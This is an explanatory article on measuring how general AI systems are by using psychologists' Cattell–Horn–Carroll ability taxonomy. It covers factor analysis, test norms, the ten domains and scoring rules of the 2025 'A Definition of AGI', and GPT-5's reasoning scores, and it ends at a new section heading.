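# Scoring the Generality of AI with Taxonomies of Human Cognitive Abilities

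## How psychologists classify human cognitive abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. It is hard to tell how close a given system is to that because AI abilities are uneven. A model may write working software but fail at something a child does easily. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure how close AI systems are using taxonomies of mental ability that psychologists developed for people. To produce a taxonomy-based score, assessors give an AI system tasks for each ability in the taxonomy, rate its results on each ability against some human level, and either add the ratings into one number or report them side by side.

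The best known scheme is *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5, two of the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, scored 27% and 57% on it. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, calls the most widely recognised taxonomy of its kind. Psychologists arrived at the list by factor analysis, and what the percentages can mean depends a good deal on that method.

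### Factor analysis, with four tests

Factor analysis is a method for explaining the correlations among many test scores by a smaller number of underlying variables, the factors. Suppose a thousand adults take four tests: vocabulary, history, matrices (choose the shape that completes a pattern) and number series (find the missing number). A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that people's scores on one predict their scores on the other perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation at all. Say the results come out like this:

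| | Vocabulary | History | Matrices | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| History | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Matrices | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Number series | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. But a single factor behind all four tests can't produce these correlations. If it did, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The vocabulary–history correlation times the matrices–number series correlation would then equal the vocabulary–matrices correlation times the history–number series correlation, since both products multiply the same four loadings. In the table, the first product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

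Two factors can produce these correlations. If vocabulary and history load on one factor and matrices and number series on another, each with a loading of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), then the tests within each pair correlate at 0.6. The two factors must correlate at 0.5 for tests from different pairs to correlate at 0.3.

That remaining 0.5 suggests a general factor, or g. If both broad factors load at about 0.71 on one higher factor, the correlation between them is 0.5. Each test then correlates with g at 0.77 × 0.71, or about 0.55. Squaring this correlation shows that g accounts for 30% of the variance in a test's scores. The part of the broad factor that is independent of g accounts for another 30%, and the other 40% is specific to the test or is measurement error.

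The arithmetic leaves several choices to the analyst, though. It produces loadings, but the analyst has to see which tests load together and name the result "acquired knowledge" or "reasoning". The top level is also optional, because two broad factors that correlate at 0.5, with nothing above them, reproduce the table exactly as well. Finally, the analyst must choose how many factors to extract. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025) applies each option in turn to the same data, taken from a classic paper by two of the founders of CHC theory. With two factors, the tests divide into reasoning and acquired knowledge. A third separates off speed, a fourth splits visual processing from reasoning, and a fifth divides speed into quick processing and quick retrieval from memory.

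Real test batteries also give less tidy results than the example. McGrew worked with Carroll in 2003 on an analysis of the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests, and finished it in 2022. The tests' loadings on the general factor ran from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50. The number series test, which fits neatly with matrices in the table above, loaded on a factor for quantitative knowledge.

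### Cattell, Horn and Carroll

Charles Spearman proposed the general factor early in the twentieth century, after noticing that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. His student Raymond Cattell thought one factor was too few and distinguished fluid ability from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is what people use to solve problems that their knowledge doesn't cover. Crystallised ability is what they have built up through schooling and experience, and vocabulary is the standard example. Fluid ability peaks around age 20 and then falls, while knowledge keeps accumulating.

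John Horn, who took a doctorate under Cattell, kept finding abilities that fitted neither of Cattell's two categories: visual and auditory processing, speed, short-term memory, longer-term storage and retrieval, and handling quantities. By 1991 Horn's list had nine or ten entries. John Carroll collected more than 460 existing datasets, some of them decades old, factor-analysed them all by one consistent method, and published the results in 1993 in an 800-page book, *Human Cognitive Abilities*. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, a paper on ageing judges, describes Horn and Carroll as having arrived at essentially the same eight to ten broad abilities. That agreement is probably the best reason to take the list seriously.

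The two theories were merged for practical reasons. Horn and Carroll met the test author Richard Woodcock in Dallas in March 1986, which led to the first individually administered test battery based on Horn and Cattell's theory. In 1999 Woodcock got Horn and Carroll to accept the umbrella name "Cattell–Horn–Carroll", mainly because one publisher was developing two test batteries at once and the teams needed a common vocabulary. McGrew, who worked with both men, compares the merger to an arranged marriage. The three theorists never announced it in a joint paper, and Carroll was annoyed that readers assumed they had agreed on a theory.

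Carroll, Horn and Cattell disagreed about g, the general factor. Carroll put it at the top of the hierarchy of abilities and suspected that it reflected something biological that affects how fast and efficiently a person processes information. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction with no single ability or brain mechanism underlying it. Sources differ on Cattell's position. McGrew places him in the middle, with several "general capacities" instead of one, while *Overemphasized "g"* puts him broadly on Horn's side. Carroll was less dogmatic than his reputation suggests, and wrote after 1993 that g might turn out to be a "mathematical artifact".

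Better data haven't settled the dispute over g. McGrew reads the 46-test analysis as support for Carroll, given Carroll's own assumptions. But a note in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* compares how well the rival models reproduce the correlations, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Carroll's model, with g and the broad factors side by side, scores 0.890. Horn's, with correlated broad factors and no g, scores 0.880, and a model with g above the broad factors scores 0.871. As in the four-test problem, the differences in fit are too small to decide much, and the note leaves the choice to theory.

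### The three strata

CHC theory has three levels, which Carroll called strata. Stratum III is the general factor, which not all researchers accept. Stratum II holds the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and working memory. Stratum I holds the narrow abilities, each of which a few similar tests can measure. Induction (working out a rule from examples) and quantitative reasoning are narrow abilities under fluid reasoning. Memory span, the length of a list that someone can repeat immediately, is a narrow ability under working memory.

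The table lists ten broad abilities with their usual codes. The tasks come from the Woodcock–Johnson V (WJ V), the 2025 edition of Woodcock's battery, as described in *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025).

| Broad ability | Code | A task that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallised ability) | Gc | Give a synonym or antonym for a word |
| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Choose the figure that completes a matrix |
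| Quantitative knowledge | Gq | Solve written arithmetic and harder calculations |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Supply the word missing from a short passage |
| Working memory | Gwm | Hear a string of numbers and repeat it backwards |
| Long-term storage, or learning efficiency | Gl | Hear a short story and retell it in detail |
| Retrieval fluency | Gr | Name as many things of one kind as possible in a minute |
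| Visual processing | Gv | Pick out the block figures that match a rotated one |
| Auditory processing | Ga | Hear separate speech sounds and blend them into a word |
| Processing speed | Gs | Tap pairs of identical numbers, row after row, for three minutes |

Psychologists disagree about how many broad abilities there are, and ten is a convenient number. Carroll's own model had eight. *Giftedness*, a review of how psychologists identify gifted people, counts 16 in an updated version, and the paper on judges mentions specialists who would accept as many as 20. Counts of the narrow abilities range from about 70 to more than 100. The lists grow partly because researchers split old entries. For instance, storage and retrieval used to be one broad ability, but the WJ V scores them separately so that a person who learns slowly doesn't look the same as one who learns well but is slow to recall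 things.

*How do we measure attention?* points out that CHC theory has no separate broad ability for attention, parts of which fall under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed.

### From answers to a rating

The number of correct answers on a test means little without knowing how other people score. Thirty correct synonyms may be remarkable for a six-year-old but poor for a lawyer. Test makers therefore give the battery to a norm sample, a large group chosen to resemble the population, and rate everyone else by comparing them with that group.

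Examiners tested the WJ V's norm sample of 5,837 people in the United States between February 2022 and August 2023. The full battery has 60 tests, too many for one person to take, so each person took about a third of them in roughly three hours. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. They also gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups so that the sample matched the census.

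Turning one person's answers into a rating takes several steps. The answers first become a W score, which depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the number right. It rests on the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the difficulty of the item. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* gives the anchor of the scale: 500 points at the age of ten. The examiner's software then looks up the median W score for the person's age, along with the spread of scores around it, and converts the difference to a standard score, on which the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points:

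standard score = 100 + 15 × (W score − median for age) ÷ spread for age

For example, a ten-year-old with a W score of 512, in an age group with a median of 500 and a spread of 12 (invented figures), has a standard score of 115. If scores follow a bell curve, the child did better than about 84% of children of the same age. A fourteen-year-old who gives the same answers, in an age group with a median of 512, gets 100. For the previous edition, the publisher labels scores from 90 to 110 "Average" and scores of 131 or more, about the top 2%, "Very Superior" (Riverside Insights, *Woodcock-Johnson IV Standard Score and Relative Proficiency Index (RPI) Interpretation Charts*).

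The same chart also has a rating based on task success rather than rank, the relative proficiency index. It estimates how often a person would succeed at tasks that typical peers get right 90% of the time. Someone 14 to 30 W points below those peers would succeed between 24% and 67% of the time, so a gap that looks modest on the W scale can mean failing most tasks that peers find easy.

These precise-looking scores depend partly on judgement. LaForte and colleagues report that the WJ V team inspected the curves of median score against age and adjusted them where they didn't rise and decline as theory predicted. When the team had to choose between the expected shape and a closer match to the sample, it favoured the expected shape.

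The WJ V's overall score, General Intellectual Ability, combines eight tests with equal weights. Earlier editions weighted the tests differently at different ages, but the test's developers stopped doing this after finding that the two methods gave almost perfectly correlated results. This is expected because people who score high on one test tend to score high on the others, so shifting weight between tests changes few people's standing. The developers also removed auditory processing from the overall score, partly because users complained that it lowered the totals of people with weak auditory skills. They removed number series because it could make people who struggle with mathematics look less able in general than they are.

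### Factors describe differences between people

Every correlation in a factor analysis is calculated across people, so factors can be found only in the scores of many people who differ, not in one person's scores, however complete. This has two consequences that are easy to forget once the factors have names like "fluid reasoning" and start to sound like parts of a mind.

CHC theory maps the abilities in which people differ, rather than everything that human thinking requires. If everyone in a sample does equally well at a task, their scores on it can't correlate with anything, so no factor for it will appear. Nearly all adults can tell a chair from a dog or follow a simple spoken request. These abilities are hard to program, but adults barely differ in them, so tests of adult ability have little reason to include them.

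Abilities that share a factor also need not share a mechanism. Long schooling improves both vocabulary and knowledge of history, so the two would correlate even if the brain handled them separately. Carroll took a lack of correlation between two abilities as a sign that the processes behind them differed, but was much slower to conclude from a correlation that the processes were the same. McGrew similarly distinguishes g as a statistical factor from whatever in the brain produces it, which nobody has identified. Human data cannot show whether the same groupings would appear among machines, so that has to be tested on machines.

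### What takes the test when the examinee is a machine

Most of the AI systems that researchers have scored this way are built around a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. Many current models also accept images and sound. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so conversations don't change them.

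The model can use only what is in its weights and what fits in its context window, which is the text and other input it can attend to at one time. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, runs any tools it may use, such as a web search or a calculator, and keeps notes or other state for it during a test. The same weights can score differently in a different harness, so testers should report which one they used.

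Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the system got right, which is easy to confuse with a percentile. A model that correctly answers 80% of the questions on a history benchmark might score higher than almost everyone or lower than most people who finished school, and the only way to find out is to give people the same questions.

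## From the CHC abilities to the ten domains of the 2025 definition

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to define AGI precisely enough to measure AI systems against the definition. They complain that people change the criteria for AGI each time a specialised system masters something that seemed to need a human mind. They define an AGI as an AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth of ability and proficiency means depth.

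The 33 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Kevin McGrew, the CHC theorist who worked with Horn and Carroll, is also an author, so at least one of the people who maintain the taxonomy supports this use of it.

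Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give a practical reason for wanting such a definition. (Adam Khoja is another of the 33.) In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. It was hard to tell how much they disagreed about the technology and how much about the meaning of "AGI". The definition gives forecasters a common target, though Khoja and Hiscott don't claim that it captures exactly what either man had in mind.

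### What the definition sets aside

Many definitions of AGI are about work and money. OpenAI's definition, quoted in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this approach because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

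The definition also excludes superhuman expertise. A system has to match what well-educated individuals can often do, but not their combined knowledge. The definition leaves out physical skill and touch too, on the grounds that they depend on the quality of a machine's sensors and motors.

The AGI Score is therefore a poor guide to danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure. A system could do either of these things with a score well below 100%.

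The 2025 definition is less clear about whether an AGI must act independently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, notes that readers can infer from the list of abilities that autonomy isn't required. But Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether performing well when prompted is enough. Two people could therefore agree on every rating of a system that only answers questions and still disagree about whether it qualifies as AGI.

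### The ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system can often complete a broad task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. In the appendices, they name the nearest CHC ability for each domain and for most of its parts. They usually write "highly related to", without claiming that the two are the same. In the table, italics mark the parts for which the appendices list no narrow CHC ability.

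| Domain | CHC broad ability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) and domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Common sense, science, social science, *history*, culture |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing (Grw) | Letters and words, reading comprehension, writing, English usage |
| Mathematical ability | Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus |
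| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Deduction, induction, *theory of mind*, *planning*, *adaptation* |
| Working memory | Working memory (Gwm) | Recall of text, sounds and images, changing lists, editing images, tracking two streams at once, *changing how a spoken sentence sounds*, *navigation*, *long videos*, *pairing pictures with words* |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage (Gl) | Associations, the gist of stories and events, exact recall of text and sets, *recall of designs* |
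| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Six kinds of fluency, *avoiding hallucination* |
| Visual processing | Visual processing (Gv) | *Perception*, image and video generation, visual reasoning, spatial scanning |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing (Ga) | Speech sounds, speech recognition, *voice*, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | Processing speed (Gs); speed of reaction and decision (Gt); in part, psychomotor speed (Gps) | Searching, comparing, reading, writing, arithmetic, four kinds of quick reaction or judgement, moving a pointer |

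The parts in italics are worth 22 of the 100 points. Some would fit easily under a CHC heading. History, for example, is a kind of knowledge. Recognising everyday objects, which is part of perception, probably has no matching narrow ability because adults barely differ at it. Others have little to do with the tests psychologists used to derive the taxonomy.

### From sixteen broad abilities to ten

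The changes are easiest to follow from a longer version of the taxonomy, in which McGrew lists 16 broad abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reproduce that list in an appendix. Starting from the 16, Hendrycks and colleagues in effect:

- drop smell (Go), touch (Gh), the sense of bodily movement (Gk) and psychomotor abilities (Gp), which leaves 12
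- merge comprehension-knowledge with domain-specific knowledge, which leaves 11
- merge processing speed, reaction and decision speed, and some psychomotor speed, which leaves nine
- split long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) into two domains, which makes ten.

The other six (reasoning, quantitative knowledge, literacy, working memory, vision and hearing) carry over one for one.

Jolakoski and colleagues instead write that the 2025 definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities and builds its domains from the rest. It is a coincidence that this leaves ten of the sixteen abilities, the same as the number of domains. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two of those six as sources. They cite domain-specific knowledge as a source for general knowledge and psychomotor speed as a partial source for speed.

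The split in long-term memory comes from recent CHC theory, as in the WJ V. It matters more in the 2025 definition because the ten domains have equal weights, and long-term memory gets two of them instead of the one it would have had under the older taxonomy.

Hendrycks and colleagues also drop g, the top level of the hierarchy. The AGI Score is a sum, not an estimate of g. They give reasoning the same weight as every other domain. In people, scores on fluid reasoning tests are good predictors of scores on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this correlation may not hold for AI systems.

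Some of the contents change even where the label stays the same. None of the five parts of general knowledge is a vocabulary test, although vocabulary is the standard example of crystallised ability. One working memory task is to edit a photograph, and its note cites visualisation, which CHC theory places under visual processing. General sequential reasoning, the CHC name for step-by-step deduction, appears in the notes for both mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

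Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the domains overlap. Following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and advanced mathematics takes reasoning as well as knowledge. Human tests also draw on overlapping abilities, but correlations between test scores help psychologists estimate how much each ability contributes to a score. Hendrycks and colleagues assign each task to a domain by judgement.

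### Abilities from outside the CHC tests

The main additions are theory of mind, planning, avoiding hallucination, image and video generation, and the quality of a synthetic voice. Smaller ones include answering questions about feature-length films, finding one's way around a filmed room, and remembering a user's preferences, such as a liking for the Oxford comma. The adaptation task, also new to the list, is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is familiar to clinicians. The examinee must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes.

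Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In one example, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Does she know about the mould? Hendrycks and colleagues put such questions under on-the-spot reasoning, although they acknowledge that answering them also takes general knowledge. The definition has no domain for social ability as a whole. It counts knowing what would make people angry as common sense and reading emotion in a face as visual perception.

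The retrieval domain is based on the CHC ability of retrieval fluency, which is how readily someone can produce ideas and words from memory. Its six fluency tasks match six narrow CHC abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues add accuracy, which is worth four of the domain's ten points. This part tests for hallucination, in which a language model makes up facts and states them fluently. For example, an assessor might ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, when he never fought there. A model that can list uses for a pencil faster than any person can therefore still do badly at retrieval.

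The CHC note for image generation cites imagery, the ability to picture things in the mind, but the link is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that people often need tools and training to reproduce a complicated mental picture, while a model computes the image directly. They include the task anyway as a stand-in for imagination, and say it isn't "a direct analogue of human ability".

The voice tasks test whether a system sounds natural and can hold a conversation without long delays or constant interruptions. The definition places these tasks in the domain for hearing, although they test speaking skills, and gives them no CHC note.

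The case for adding abilities like these is reasonable, since CHC theory leaves out what nearly everyone does equally well. A list that followed human test batteries strictly might give no credit for natural conversation, which machines can't do automatically. But the evidence behind the taxonomy doesn't extend to the additions. A century of factor analysis gives some support to grouping word fluency with ideational fluency (thinking up many ideas on a theme), but none to grouping either with hallucination. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* usefully distinguishes CHC theory, which has an independent origin, from the choice of tests, weights and pass marks for AI, which came later and which authors need to disclose. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose most of this. For example, they describe their weights as one of many possible configurations and refer readers to published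 discussions of the theory's limitations.

### Whether any adult would score 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their limitations section that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than having a college degree. Their defining sentence, however, suggests that a well-educated adult would get full marks. Todd obscures this difference by writing that 100% "represents the human level".

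The tests use different standards. On the speed tasks, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. For full marks on induction, it has to reach the 90th percentile of a human population on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern-completion puzzles. Full marks in calculus require multivariable calculus, which many well-educated adults have never studied.

Hendrycks and colleagues report no total score for a human. The closest figure comes from Khoja and Hiscott, who report that people average 88.9% on a subset of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test that counts towards visual processing. The pass mark on the full test is 80%, so the average person would probably pass it, but the test accounts for only a small part of the total score.

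The scoring rules imply that well-educated adults would have a mean AGI Score of at most roughly 92%. The ten speed tasks are worth one point each, and a system earns the point by matching or beating the average well-educated adult. Six fluency tasks work in much the same way, with the "typical" well-educated adult as the standard. About half of well-educated adults must fall below the middle of their own group on any one of these 16 tasks, so they would lose about eight points on average, even if they got everything else right.

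Very few people would get all 16 points. If the tasks were unrelated, the chance of being above average on every one would be 1 in 65,536. Human abilities correlate, which raises the chance. Suppose scores follow bell curves and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5, which is fairly high. Each score then behaves like a random draw for that task minus a draw shared by all the tasks. A person is above average on every task only if the shared draw is the smallest of the 17, and each draw is equally likely to be the smallest. So the chance is 1 in 17, or about 6%.

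Some points may be out of reach for everyone. One point is for generating short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. A person can film a bear, or animate one over several weeks, but neither is really what the task calls for. Taken literally, a score of 100% therefore probably describes a composite rather than any actual adult. This composite is at least average at the quick tasks, well above average at the hard ones, and able to produce video on request.

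The composite also has an American bias. The knowledge tests rely heavily on Advanced Placement exams, taken mostly by US high school pupils, and one sample question asks who the US president is. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and lean towards the United States.

How much any of this matters depends on how people use the score. *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a LessWrong post that predates the 2025 definition, objects to people presenting AGI as a human-level milestone and then calling it distant because models fall short of a standard that almost no humans meet. The post is mainly about definitions that require AI to do anything any human can do. Hendrycks and colleagues don't go that far, but a milder version of the objection still applies to them. Khoja's forecast sets the threshold at a score above 95%, and by the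 estimate above, even that is more than the average well-educated adult would get.

In *a bad definition of agi*, another LessWrong post, a critic asks whether the claim is that some AGIs would score 100% or that all would. The critic argues that the second claim is false, citing the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like animals think as a person only in packs. An artificial version, with parts that are stupid alone and clever together, could fail because assessors disable external tools on some of the tests. The critic also wonders why a search tool counts as a workaround when chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, does not.

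A simpler argument against the second claim is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, and most of them would score below 100%. A full score therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence. It might still be sufficient, though Todd doubts this too, expecting that some missing abilities will be too hard to turn into a benchmark.

### How others have used the mapping

Some researchers have reused the ten domains unchanged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the list and the published ratings, and changes only how the ratings are combined. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) relabels the domains with CHC codes and treats them as a measure of a system's cognitive endowment. It adds separate scales for what an agent does with that endowment, including tool use, self-revision, social coordination, embodiment and economic output.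 The codes make the list look closer to the human taxonomy than it is, because a reader can't tell from a label like "Ga" that the domain includes the sound of a synthetic voice.

Other papers have derived different domains from CHC theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reduces the taxonomy to five: quantitative, fluid, visual, language, and sensory and motor abilities. Its language domain merges comprehension-knowledge, auditory processing, and reading and writing, which the 2025 definition keeps separate. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same five domains to compare language models with older programs for analogy and metaphor. Both papers class the first four domains as cognitive and treat sensory and motor abilities as a separate major category, though the 2025 definition leaves out movement entirely. Neither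 paper has a separate domain for memory, which takes up three of the ten domains in the 2025 definition. Since both schemes are based on CHC theory, the theory evidently doesn't determine what a generality score should contain.

Jolakoski and colleagues run the mapping backwards. They are modelling how reliance on AI might change human reasoning over decades, and for this they need a single number for machine capability on the same scale as two human variables, fluid and crystallised intelligence. They assign reasoning, working memory and speed to the fluid side, where GPT-5 earned 14 of 30 points, or 46.7%. Knowledge, literacy, mathematics and the two long-term memory domains go to the crystallised side, where it earned 33 of 50, or 66%. They leave out vision and hearing because CHC theory treats these as distinct from both. A formula then combines the two sides:

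composite = 100 + (fluid + crystallised − 200) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

Here r is the assumed correlation between fluid and crystallised intelligence, set at 0.65. GPT-5 scores 51.9 and the model's human baseline is 95.7, a ratio of 0.543.

They also tested how much the ratio depends on which domains are assigned to each side. Adding vision and hearing to one side or the other changes it only slightly, to 0.550 or 0.516. The two memory domains affect it far more. Moving them to the fluid side raises the ratio to 0.658, and leaving them out raises it to 0.719, largely because GPT-5 scored zero on storage.

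A deeper problem is that the formula treats 46.7% of the available points as if it were an IQ of 46.7. An IQ of 100 is average, and 46.7 would be about three and a half standard deviations below that, whereas a score of 100 on the 2025 definition means mastery of everything tested. Jolakoski and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation, and describe the ratio as a calibration for their model rather than a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

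## How an ability becomes test tasks and a rating

To rate a system under the 2025 definition, a grader takes each part of a domain, reads what it requires, gives the system tasks of that kind and compares the results with a pass mark. Speech recognition, which is worth four of the ten points for auditory processing, illustrates all of these steps. A note relates it to two narrow CHC abilities, telling speech sounds apart and understanding speech through distortion. The task is to transcribe speech, and the example recordings include a TED talk and a scene from *Goodfellas*. The pass marks are human error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. A system earns two points if it gets fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong on the clean recordings, and all four if it also gets fewer than 12.69% wrong on the harder ones.

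The appendices also require graders to switch off search and other tools when testing common sense, arithmetic and hallucination, so that a system can't look up what it doesn't know. Search stays on for current affairs, since nobody could answer those questions without following the news.

### Tasks instead of a dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is a list of tasks, and graders can test each task with any suitable questions. They write that it is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset". One reason not to use a fixed dataset is that it usually covers only part of the ability it is named after, so a system can do well on it without being able to do the task. Another is that datasets age, while a task description lets graders use the best tests available at the time. For the same reasons, solving the example items in the appendices doesn't prove that a system can do the task.

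Anyone may do the grading, by hand if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different estimates of the AGI Score, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. This differs greatly from the human test batteries behind CHC theory. A score on the WJ V means much the same thing in two clinics because both examiners ask the same questions and compare the scores with the same norms.

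How much the grader has to judge varies a lot by domain. Every part of on-the-spot reasoning has a numerical pass mark, while only two of the ten points for working memory do. By a count of the appendices, 49 of the 100 points across all domains have a numerical pass mark for at least part of the task. Another 15 depend on matching an average or typical well-educated adult, but the appendices give no figure for how fast or fluent that adult is. For the remaining 36, including two for a voice that sounds natural and not robotic, the grader has only a description and some examples.

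### The scoring rules

The parts don't all turn results into points in the same way.

| Kind of rule | Example | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bands | Raven's matrices, rated once in words and once in pictures | Below the 50th percentile of people, 0; from the 50th, 1; from the 90th, 2 |
| Capped credit | Science | Top exam marks in one of physics, chemistry and biology, 1; in two or three, 2 |
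| Two levels | Algebra | School-level problems, 1; competition problems as well, 2 |
| One or all | Visual perception | Proficient at one of five tasks, 2; at all five, 4 |
| All or nothing | Hallucination | A rate under 5% on SimpleQA, 4; otherwise 0 |
| Comparison with an adult | Each of the ten speed tasks | At least as fast as the average well-educated adult, 1 |

The science exams are Advanced Placement tests, on which the top mark of 5 puts a pupil at roughly the 80th percentile or better of test takers. A system can earn credit for at most two subjects, because the aim is to check whether it knows an appreciable amount of science rather than all of it. A system that knows no biology can therefore get full marks. The same cap applies to history, which has four subjects, and to social science, which has five.

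The perception rule is harder to defend because it gives two points both to a system that, of the five tasks, can only recognise objects and to a system that has mastered four of them.

The effect of a pass mark on the rating depends on its wording as well as its number. Hendrycks and colleagues call some marks sufficient. A system that scores 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic puzzles, gets both points for deduction, provided that it hasn't memorised the answers. If it scores lower, the grader has to look for more evidence. They call other marks necessary. A system that scores below 87.5% on FANToM, which tests the ability to track what different people in a conversation know, can't get the points for theory of mind. If it reaches the mark, the grader still needs more evidence to award them. Some marks are looser, such as the one for LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, where a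 score above 55% only "suggests proficiency".

Some benchmark scores that are accepted as sufficient for an ability also cover only part of it. A system gets both arithmetic points if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, even though one of those points is meant for plain calculation with numbers of up to five digits. A system could earn both points by doing well on word problems with small numbers and still get 15,267 ÷ 721 wrong without a calculator.

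The hallucination rule doesn't define its key term. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, which the system must answer without search. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions, 4 of them incorrectly, and declines the rest. It has hallucinated on 4% of all the questions, which is a pass, or on 8% of the questions it answered, which is a fail. A model that declined every question would make no errors, so a sensible grader would also want some evidence of knowledge. Four points depend on how the grader resolves this, compared with two for all of science.

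### On-the-spot reasoning, part by part

GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-4 earned none.

| Part | Test and pass mark | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0: 86% is sufficient | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | Raven's matrices: percentile bands, in words and in pictures | 2 of 4 |
| Theory of mind | FANToM, 87.5%, and ToMBench, 85.4%: both necessary | 2 of 2 |
| Planning | Natural Plan, 90%, and PlanBench BlocksWorld, 90%: both necessary | 1 of 1 |
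| Adaptation | Wisconsin Card Sorting Test: fewer than 15 errors is sufficient | 0 of 1 |

In a typical deduction item, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited a teacher, Tony. If Mark drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit Tony only with an appointment, and he had none. It follows that Mark didn't visit Tony, so he went to the gym and therefore didn't drive. The pass marks for deduction and theory of mind are people's scores on the same benchmarks.

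The planning example is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. Direct flights run only between London and each of the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two flight days must count towards both the departure city and the arrival city. London has to come in the middle and Bucharest last, which puts Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The 90% marks for planning are round numbers, with no human score given for comparison.

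For induction, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote two private sets of Raven's puzzles, each with a version in words and a version in pictures. GPT-5's published rating of two could mean either that it reached the 90th percentile in one format and was below average in the other, or that it was above average in both but exceptional in neither.

The percentile for each format is an average, apparently of the percentiles on the two sets. (The wording could also mean an average across the two formats, but that would leave a single rating worth at most two points.) A system can miss a point because percentiles are averaged instead of standard scores. For example, a system at the 99th percentile on one set and the 79th on the other averages 89, just short of the second point. As standard scores, where the mean is 100, those results are about 135 and 112. Their average, 123.5, is at the 94th percentile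 and would earn the point.

GPT-5's zero for adaptation is the oddest rating of the five. Making fewer than 15 errors on the card-sorting test, whose hidden rule changes, is enough to earn the point, but making more doesn't strictly imply a zero. Other researchers have given this test to language models and got quite different results.

### When other researchers give the same tests

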